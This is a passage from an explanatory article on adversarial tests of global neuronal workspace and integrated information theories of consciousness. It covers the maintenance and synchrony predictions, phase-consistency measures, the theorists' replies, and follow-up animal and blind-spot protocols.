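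The argument about coarse recordings is plausible, and Ferrante and colleagues list the lack of single-neuron data as a limitation. But it comes late, because the theory leaders had agreed beforehand that this combination of methods was the most conclusive available. Decoding from the PFC was also among GNW's most critical predictions. If the recordings could not have detected orientation in the PFC, that part of the test could not have supported GNW either.

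Dehaene's other suggestion, that participants may never have been aware of orientation, is harder to accept. It is difficult to imagine someone looking straight at a large face for a second without seeing which way it is turned, even if they don't think about it.

### Two bursts or continuous activity

The prediction about maintenance concerns what happens in the brain while a picture stays in view. GNW's supporters expect ignition when the picture appears and again when it vanishes, with activity-silent maintenance in between. Melloni and colleagues compare this to working memory, where prefrontal firing can fall to baseline while a person holds an item in mind and build up again shortly before they need it. During the quiet interval, the workspace is free for other thoughts. IIT's supporters expect posterior activity to last as long as the experience does.

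Suppose a face stays on the screen for one second. GNW's supporters expect a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after it appears and another 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after it disappears, which is 1.3 to 1.5 seconds into the trial. IIT's supporters expect posterior activity throughout the first second and none after that. The table applies the same reasoning to all three durations. "GNW" marks when that theory's supporters expect prefrontal activity, and "IIT" marks when its supporters expect posterior activity.

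| Picture stays on for | 0.3 to 0.5 s | 0.8 to 1.0 s | 1.3 to 1.5 s | 1.8 to 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Both | GNW | Neither | Neither |
| 1.0 s | Both | IIT | GNW | Neither |
| 1.5 s | Both | IIT | IIT | GNW |

The earliest window cannot distinguish the theories, and Ferrante and colleagues fitted their models of activity only to the other three. An electrode that responds only when a picture appears therefore seems unresponsive in this analysis. For GNW, the electrode-by-electrode analysis effectively tests whether the PFC responds when the picture disappears.

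### Which electrodes followed the picture

The main analysis used high-gamma activity (70 to 150 cycles a second) in iEEG recordings from trials with irrelevant pictures. This activity closely follows the firing of nearby neurons. In posterior areas, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown. Twelve of them, mostly in early visual cortex, showed this pattern for every category of picture. The other 13, in the ventral temporal cortex, showed it only for particular categories, mostly faces.

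IIT passed this part of the test. Its supporters expected activity to last as long as the face was shown, and 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes in the posterior hot zone (15%) followed that pattern. Although IIT can accommodate a sparse substrate, most of the other electrodes responded only briefly when the face appeared.

In the PFC, 123 of 655 electrodes responded to the appearance of a picture. None showed the preregistered pattern of a response at onset and another at offset, and the Bayes factors favoured its absence at every electrode. The analysis could detect the pattern, since it did so in about ten electrodes in visual cortex.

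There are two small exceptions. In an exploratory analysis that did not fix the timing in advance, one electrode in the inferior frontal sulcus responded at both onset and offset, but only 0.15 seconds after each, too early for the predicted ignition. The preregistration also allowed the theories' predictions to be met in other signals, and the *Supplementary Information* lists one PFC electrode that fitted GNW's pattern in evoked potentials, the average voltage response to a picture. Two other PFC electrodes fitted IIT's sustained pattern in the same signal. With 655 electrodes and several signals, a few matches of either kind are not surprising, and they are not enough to confirm GNW's prediction.

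Activity alone does not show that content lasts, so the team also compared patterns of activity at different moments. If the brain is still representing a face after a second, the pattern should resemble the one for other faces more than the one for objects. This was true in posterior areas for the full 1.5 seconds the pictures were shown, but in the PFC only near the start, even when the pictures were relevant to the task. Ferrante and colleagues also looked for the offset response in an earlier window and in a separate decoding analysis aligned to the moment of disappearance, but found it in neither.

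The results for finer details fit IIT less well. Posterior areas kept information about the identity of objects, letters and false fonts, but not of faces. Information about face orientation was weak and disappeared after half a second, although the face was still on the screen. IIT passed because its prediction required only one feature to last. The consortium nevertheless calls the loss of orientation information an informative challenge, since orientation is part of what people see and the same areas had carried it clearly at the start.

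IIT's supporters reply that small eye movements become more frequent after half a second. These shift the image on the retina, so different neurons in early visual cortex would then represent the low-level detail, and few electrodes covered that region. This could explain the loss of orientation information. The explanation would be more convincing if the team had measured how the eye movements affected the patterns.

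In the MEG data, none of the theories' models fitted gamma activity, and comparisons of patterns over time supported neither theory. Slower, alpha-band activity did show onset and offset responses in some places, including the anterior cingulate cortex, one of GNW's prefrontal areas. But this result changed with the analysis settings, and the signal could have leaked from posterior areas. The evidence on maintenance therefore comes almost entirely from iEEG, which had the smallest sample and no separate group for testing.

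### How firmly GNW was committed to an offset response

The protocol's wording on ignition at offset varies. When describing the theories, Melloni and colleagues write that a brief ignition is expected at offset "if this offset is consciously detected". In the planned analyses, they say that ignition follows onset and "possibly" offset. In their summary of the hypotheses for Experiment 1, they list activity at onset and offset without qualification. The preregistered rule, as Ferrante and colleagues report it, was also unqualified. GNW would be challenged if transient prefrontal activation at onset and offset did not appear.

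The qualifications predate the results and support Dehaene's statement in his February 2026 lecture that the offset response is not a core prediction of GNW and depends on where attention is. In the same lecture, he concedes that this was the prediction that "did not work".

But these qualifications make the failure only somewhat less serious. Taken literally, "possibly" would make the prediction impossible to fail, and the two sides can't have meant that, because they wrote a rule for failing it. The condition about conscious detection is more reasonable, but Experiment 1 did not measure whether people noticed the pictures disappear. The protocol assumed that participants saw each picture for as long as it was there, and someone who is still seeing a large picture at the centre of the screen when it disappears would normally notice. To use the condition as a defence, GNW's supporters need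 independent evidence that participants did not notice.

### Whether the experience lasted as long as the picture

Dehaene replies that participants may have been conscious of each picture only briefly, then turned their thoughts elsewhere while it was still on screen. Its disappearance gave them no useful information, so they may never have consciously attended to it. On this view, the short prefrontal burst matches the length of the experience, and the lasting posterior activity is unconscious processing. He suggests making the disappearance more interesting, for example by having an object pass behind a screen.

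This account differs from the protocol's activity-silent maintenance, in which a long experience could continue while the workspace was quiet, because in the reply the experience itself is short. The change lets GNW explain the missing offset response, but it also implies that the participants were mostly not maintaining a conscious picture, so Experiment 1 provided little evidence about how the brain maintains one.

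The consortium doubts that weak signals explain the missing PFC response to the offsets, because visual areas responded clearly to them and the PFC responded strongly to the onsets of the same pictures. It also argues that a blank screen is a new experience, which the workspace should have registered in some way.

Dehaene has since worked with Alex Lepauvre, Micha Engeser and Melloni on a way to measure how long a picture occupies the workspace. The method uses the psychological refractory period, the delay in responding to a second task when it arrives too soon after a first. In *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, Dehaene (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people compared numbers and then judged the pitch of a tone. When the tone came soon after the number task began, the early brain response to the tone kept its normal timing but a later one was delayed. Dehaene interprets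 this to mean that the tone stays outside consciousness until the workspace is free. People are poor at noticing this delay. In a related study, participants judged that the second stimulus arrived as the first task ended or later, when it had in fact come earlier.

*Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* (2026) applies this method to visual stimuli of different durations, with sounds timed to their onset or offset. The appearance of a picture slowed responses to the sound even when the picture was irrelevant and needed no response. Its disappearance had a much weaker and less consistent effect. The length of the delay resembled the timing of prefrontal decoding in the iEEG data. Lepauvre, Engeser and colleagues argued in *How Does the Brain Sustain Visual Experiences* (2025) that the iEEG results challenge GNW if experience lasts as long as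 the picture is shown. The dual-task results give a reason to doubt that it does.

These findings make it more believable that participants paid little conscious attention to the offsets, and therefore that the protocol's condition was not met. They are weaker evidence about how long people saw the pictures, because the method measures how long something occupies central processing, which only a supporter of GNW would equate with how long it is experienced. A supporter of IIT can say that a face stops occupying central processing after a few hundred milliseconds but the person continues to see it. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need participants' own estimates of how long each picture stayed in mind, which Dehaene has also called for.

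## Synchrony between brain areas and what a failed prediction shows

The third prediction of Experiment 1 concerns communication between brain areas. When a person looks at a face, the fusiform face area responds strongly. IIT's supporters expect its activity to synchronize with activity in early visual cortex (V1 and V2) for as long as the person sees the face. GNW's supporters expect it to synchronize briefly with activity in the PFC, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appears. For objects, the predictions are the same, but with the lateral occipital cortex in place of the face area.

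### Why each theory needs synchrony

According to GNW, the PFC has to exchange information with whichever visual area is processing the current content. Melloni and colleagues describe this exchange as a temporary state of long-range interaction, and expect it to appear as synchrony in the beta or gamma range, the faster brain rhythms. It would be hard to say that the PFC was broadcasting information about a face if it held that information but never interacted with the face area.

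IIT's supporters start from the experience of seeing a face, in which a person sees that it is a face and also sees its contours and location. High-level visual areas supply the general category, and V1 and V2 supply the contours and location. According to IIT, "relations" bind these into one experience, and a relation exists where the causes and effects of different neurons overlap. Neurons connected in this way should tend to be active in synchrony. The face and its contours stay bound together for as long as the person sees them, so the synchrony should last too. Ferrante and colleagues looked for it mainly in the gamma range because gamma activity is closely linked to the firing of neurons, which IIT treats as part of the physical substrate of consciousness.

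Under the preregistered rule, results would challenge IIT if there was no sustained, content-specific synchrony between the category-selective areas and V1/V2. They would challenge GNW if there was no brief synchrony between the category-selective areas and the PFC in the predicted window. "Content-specific" means that the face area synchronises more when people see faces than when they see objects, and the object area does the reverse. The test was critical for both theories. The main analysis used irrelevant pictures that stayed on the screen for 1.0 or 1.5 seconds.

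### How pairwise phase consistency works

The phase of a rhythm is its position in the cycle, written as an angle. If two areas are synchronised, the difference between their phases should be about the same on every trial. The preregistered measure, pairwise phase consistency (PPC), compares that difference across every possible pair of trials:

PPC = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × the sum, over all pairs of trials j and k, of cos(θj − θk)

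Here N is the number of trials and θj is the phase difference between the two areas on trial j. Suppose there are three trials, with phase differences of 0, 0 and 90 degrees:

| Pair of trials | Gap between their phase differences | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 90° | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 90° | 0 |

The cosines add up to 1, and multiplying by 2 / (3 × 2) gives a PPC of one third. Three identical phase differences would give 1, even if they were all 90 degrees, because a steady lag counts as much as exact simultaneity. Random phase differences give 0 on average, however many trials there are. This is useful here because some simpler measures come out too high when there are few trials.

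Ferrante's team calculated the PPC at each frequency and moment, then subtracted the value for one category from the value for the other.

A high PPC does not prove that two areas are communicating. If every picture sets off a wave in V1 after 0.1 seconds and another in the face area after 0.15 seconds, the lag will be the same on every trial even if neither area influences the other. Analysts therefore have to check how much of the synchrony remains once they remove the average response to the picture.

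### What the recordings showed

In the iEEG data, category-selective areas synchronised with V1/V2, but only within about the first 0.75 seconds and at low frequencies, from 2 to 25 cycles a second. The response to the picture explained most of this synchrony. Ferrante and colleagues found no content-specific synchrony between the category-selective areas and the PFC in the predicted window. In MEG, the face area synchronised with both V1/V2 and the PFC, but again early, at low frequencies and mostly because of the response to the picture. On the preregistered measure, neither theory's prediction came true.

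The evidence for no effect is modest. The iEEG Bayes factors ranged from 1.15 to 4.9 for IIT's prediction and from 2.62 to 5.32 for GNW's. If an effect was initially as likely as not, a factor of 1.15 is close to no evidence, since it raises the probability of no effect from 50% to only 53%. A factor of 5.32 raises it to 84%.

The MEG Bayes factors for gamma synchrony were all above 3, but they deserve less weight than that suggests. The MEG analysis also missed sustained gamma activity in posterior areas that the intracranial electrodes recorded, so it was unlikely to detect sustained gamma synchrony.

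### The measure that suited GNW better

After the phase analysis did not find the predicted synchrony, the team tried dynamic functional connectivity, which tests whether the strength of the signals in two areas rises and falls together. This can happen even when the areas' rhythms are not aligned. Phase is hard to estimate from electrodes that pool many neurons, so an amplitude-based measure may be less sensitive to noise. The team removed the average response to the picture before calculating connectivity.

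| Measure | Connection with V1/V2 | Connection with the PFC |
|---|---|---|
| Phase, iEEG | Brief, low-frequency | None in the predicted window |
| Phase, MEG | Early, low-frequency, for faces | Early, low-frequency, for faces |
| Amplitude, iEEG | Brief, for objects; little for faces | Gamma range, in the predicted window, for faces and objects |
| Amplitude, MEG | Brief, low-frequency, for faces | Brief, low-frequency, for faces |
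| fMRI | For faces only | For faces only, in the inferior frontal gyrus |

GNW's supporters had hoped to see the iEEG amplitude result, and Dehaene counts it among the findings that his theory predicted and IIT did not. The result was another setback for IIT because the connection with V1/V2 did not last.

fMRI added something for both sides. The face area was more strongly connected with V1/V2 and with the inferior frontal gyrus when people saw faces. But fMRI is too slow to show how long the connection lasted, and the reported analysis combined relevant and irrelevant pictures to gain statistical power, where the preregistration had called for separate tests. For objects, fMRI found nothing, and 62% to 94% of prefrontal voxels gave evidence of no connection.

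The amplitude result should count for less than a preregistered one. The team added the measure because the planned one had found nothing, and each extra measure is another chance of a false positive. With two independent tests that each have a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is nearly 10%. Nobody had agreed beforehand what an amplitude result would mean for either theory. In the result's favour, GNW's supporters had named the time window in advance, and the team applied the same measure to both theories. The preregistered prediction still failed, but the amplitude result is a good reason to preregister an amplitude test next time.

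### From a missing effect to a challenged theory

The consortium regards the lack of sustained synchrony as the most direct challenge to IIT. Its argument has this form:

1. If IIT is right, category-selective areas and V1/V2 stay synchronised in the gamma range while a person sees a picture.
2. If they had been synchronised, the recordings would have detected it.
3. The recordings did not detect it.
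4. Therefore something in IIT, or in what its supporters inferred from it, is wrong.

The argument is valid, and the same steps apply to GNW with the PFC in place of V1/V2. People disagree about whether IIT implies gamma synchrony and whether the recordings could have detected it, but few dispute what the preregistered analysis found.

### Whether IIT implies gamma synchrony

According to IIT, an experience is a cause-effect structure whose parts are bound by relations, and these relations depend on overlapping causes and effects. To predict what an electrode will record, one must also assume that this overlap makes active neurons synchronise and that the synchrony falls in the gamma range. These are assumptions about physiology, and IIT could still be correct if either were false.

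In their response to the results, Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi suggest that the prediction may have specified the wrong frequencies, and that slower rhythms may better reveal interactions over a wider area. They point to the synchrony between category-selective areas and V1/V2 at 2 to 25 cycles a second, which the iEEG data did not show for the PFC.

This reply is not convincing as it stands. The low-frequency synchrony was mostly a by-product of the response to the picture, and it disappeared within 0.75 seconds, while the picture was still on the screen. It therefore doesn't support the claim that synchrony lasts as long as the experience. Switching to lower frequencies also abandons the original reason for choosing gamma, which was its link with neuronal firing.

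Some critics of IIT doubt the connection between theory and prediction more broadly. In September 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They argued, among other things, that the experiments had tested predictions made by particular theorists that did not follow logically from IIT's core ideas. In a 2025 commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*, the critics argued that the core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal that IIT accounts for consciousness in objective, testable terms.

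If the letter is right about the experiments, IIT's successes in Experiment 1 don't support the theory, and the missing synchrony doesn't count against it. The criticism applies well to the prediction about location, which IIT's supporters had themselves called auxiliary. It applies less well to synchrony, because the idea that relations bind an experience together is part of the theory itself. But nobody has calculated how much gamma synchrony the relations in a human visual cortex should produce. The prediction rests on a plausible argument, so its failure could mean that the argument was wrong rather than the theory.

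GNW has a similar gap. Its core requires the PFC and visual areas to share information, but they might do this without synchronizing their rhythms. The amplitude result gives GNW's supporters some reason to argue that they do.

### Whether the recordings could have detected it

Boly, Koch and Tononi make a stronger case when they question the recordings. V1/V2 had 12 electrodes, compared with 472 in the PFC, and only a minority of those 12 stayed active during the longer pictures. In the amplitude analysis, the comparisons with V1/V2 used data from four patients, while those with the PFC used data from 19 for faces and 14 for objects.

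They also object to how the team selected electrodes. The team had planned to use only sites that stayed active throughout the picture, because IIT's prediction applies only to those, but relaxed this rule because so few electrodes were available. Boly, Koch and Tononi argue that the looser rule included many sites unlikely to belong to the neural correlates of consciousness, which might have hidden sustained synchrony. Ferrante and colleagues report that restricting the analysis to active electrodes gave similar results. This resolves the concern about bias but not the one about poor coverage, since the stricter rule leaves even fewer electrodes.

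For MEG, IIT's supporters object that the team located the category-selective signal from the broad response in the first half-second, not from sustained gamma activity, so the signal may have mixed active areas with inactive ones. They also think that the small eye movements they blame for the loss of orientation information could have hidden synchrony. As the image shifted, dense coverage would show the synchrony moving from one electrode to the next, but 12 electrodes could miss it.

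The consortium accepts that sparse sampling might explain the result, but says the study offered the best conditions so far for testing the prediction. Those conditions may still not have been good. The theory leaders approved the combination of methods in advance, but they could not have known where surgeons would place the electrodes or that the iEEG sample would fall short of its target.

The evidence against GNW's synchrony prediction is stronger than the evidence against IIT's, because coverage of the PFC was good and all the iEEG Bayes factors were above 2.6. The prediction matters more to IIT, since few other theories share it, but it was poorly tested in the one place that mattered. "Not confirmed" would therefore be a fairer description of IIT's result than "refuted".

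### How theories may respond to failure

The consortium draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists can reasonably keep a theory after a failed prediction by revising its details. A research programme is progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions that succeed, and degenerating if they only explain away each failure. The consortium adds that revisions have a downside, because the theory itself motivated the details that have to change. It is also cautious about the successful predictions, since other theories predicted many of the same results.

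By this standard, the suggestion about lower frequencies isn't yet progress for IIT. It would be if the theory's supporters named a frequency band, predicted that synchrony there would outlast the response to the picture, and then found this in new data. GNW's supporters would likewise have to specify an amplitude effect before looking for it.

### Recording from single neurons and disturbing the PFC

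A second collaboration is testing the two theories in macaques and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe the plan in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Macaques try to detect target faces or objects, and mice try to detect target gratings or tones. Irrelevant stimuli appear between the targets. Thin probes record individual neurons in five brain areas at once.

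The team will again use pairwise phase consistency, but will measure it between the firing of single neurons and the local electrical rhythm around other neurons. This removes much of the blurring that comes from pooling thousands of cells. The tests of IIT will include only neurons and signals that increase their activity during the stimulus, which addresses the complaint about loose selection. The team also aims to keep recording until a Bayes factor reaches 10 in either direction, up to a fixed maximum number of sessions.

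GNW passes the connectivity test only if synchrony increases soon after stimulus onset between all three pairings of prefrontal, parietal and sensory areas. IIT passes only if synchrony increases within sensory areas while the stimulus lasts, and in macaques also between higher and lower sensory areas. But the macaque sensory sites are both in the inferior temporal cortex, well beyond V1 and V2. Boly, Koch and Tononi had said that animal recordings with denser coverage of V1/V2 might be needed to settle the matter, and this protocol does not provide them. In mice, the probes reach primary visual cortex but no higher visual area with which it could synchronise.

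The team will also interfere with the PFC, which is the larger advance. Recordings from people can show that prefrontal activity accompanies an experience, but not that the experience depends on it. On some trials, the researchers will electrically stimulate the macaques' PFC for the first half-second that a picture is shown. In mice, they will silence the PFC by using light to switch on inhibitory neurons. GNW's supporters expect these interventions to change how accurately a classifier can identify the stimulus from activity in parietal cortex, and to reduce that accuracy in mice. IIT's supporters expect parietal or sensory areas to still carry the information.

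The predictions of GNW and IIT could both hold. If silencing the PFC cut decoding accuracy in a mouse's parietal cortex from 90% to 70%, accuracy would have fallen, as GNW predicts for mice, but stayed above chance, as IIT predicts. The test also measures information in the brain and assumes that the animals consciously see or hear the stimuli.

GNW's supporters have changed their account of what happens after ignition. In the 2023 protocol, a silent store then held the content. According to Gibbons and colleagues, GNW now predicts that the workspace actively maintains the content for as long as the person remains conscious of the stimulus, with only a weak commitment to a response at offset. The pass rule for timing requires prefrontal and parietal content only around onset, so GNW could pass even if the new claim about maintenance is false. In Lakatos's terms, the revision removes a failed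 prediction without putting another to the test.

### Scoring theories by accumulated evidence

Another collaboration, Intrepid, takes a different view of how much a failed prediction should count against a theory. It compares IIT with two theories based on predictive processing, the idea that perception depends on the brain's internal models of the world. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its experiments.

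Each eye has a blind spot where it receives no visual input, and the corresponding patch of visual cortex is wired differently from its surroundings. IIT's supporters predict that space there will feel slightly smaller, because the wiring affects the cause-effect structure even where there is no activity. Supporters of active inference, a rival theory, expect judgements of distance to be less precise but not biased, while supporters of neurorepresentationalism, the other rival, expect little or no distortion. Participants will judge distances, areas and curved motion near the blind spot, with nothing shown inside it. This experiment comes closer than Experiment 1 to testing a claim that only IIT makes, so it partly meets the open letter's objection.

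Each side has stated its confidence in each prediction as low, medium or high. The team plans to turn the predictions into statistical models and calculate how probable the data are under each one, using a method that Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston proposed in 2023. It can then combine results from different experiments. For example, the distance judgements might be four times as probable under active inference as under IIT, and the area judgements twice as probable under IIT as under active inference. If the two sets of data are independent, together they are twice as probable under active inference. No single result refutes a theory, and a weak test changes the combined result only a little. If COGITATE had scored its theories this way, the sparse recordings from V1/V2 would probably have counted only slightly against IIT.

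The scheme replaces verbal weights with numbers, but people still have to choose some of the numbers. As Abbatecola and colleagues acknowledge, the theories predicted the direction of the effects but not their size. If "smaller" may mean any shrinkage from 0 to 50%, a precisely measured shrinkage of 2% is only a tenth as probable as it would be under a range of 0 to 5%. Whoever sets the range can therefore raise or lower IIT's score. A theory could also come out ahead merely because its rivals did worse, even if the result was one that none of the three predicted, such as space near the blind spot feeling larger.
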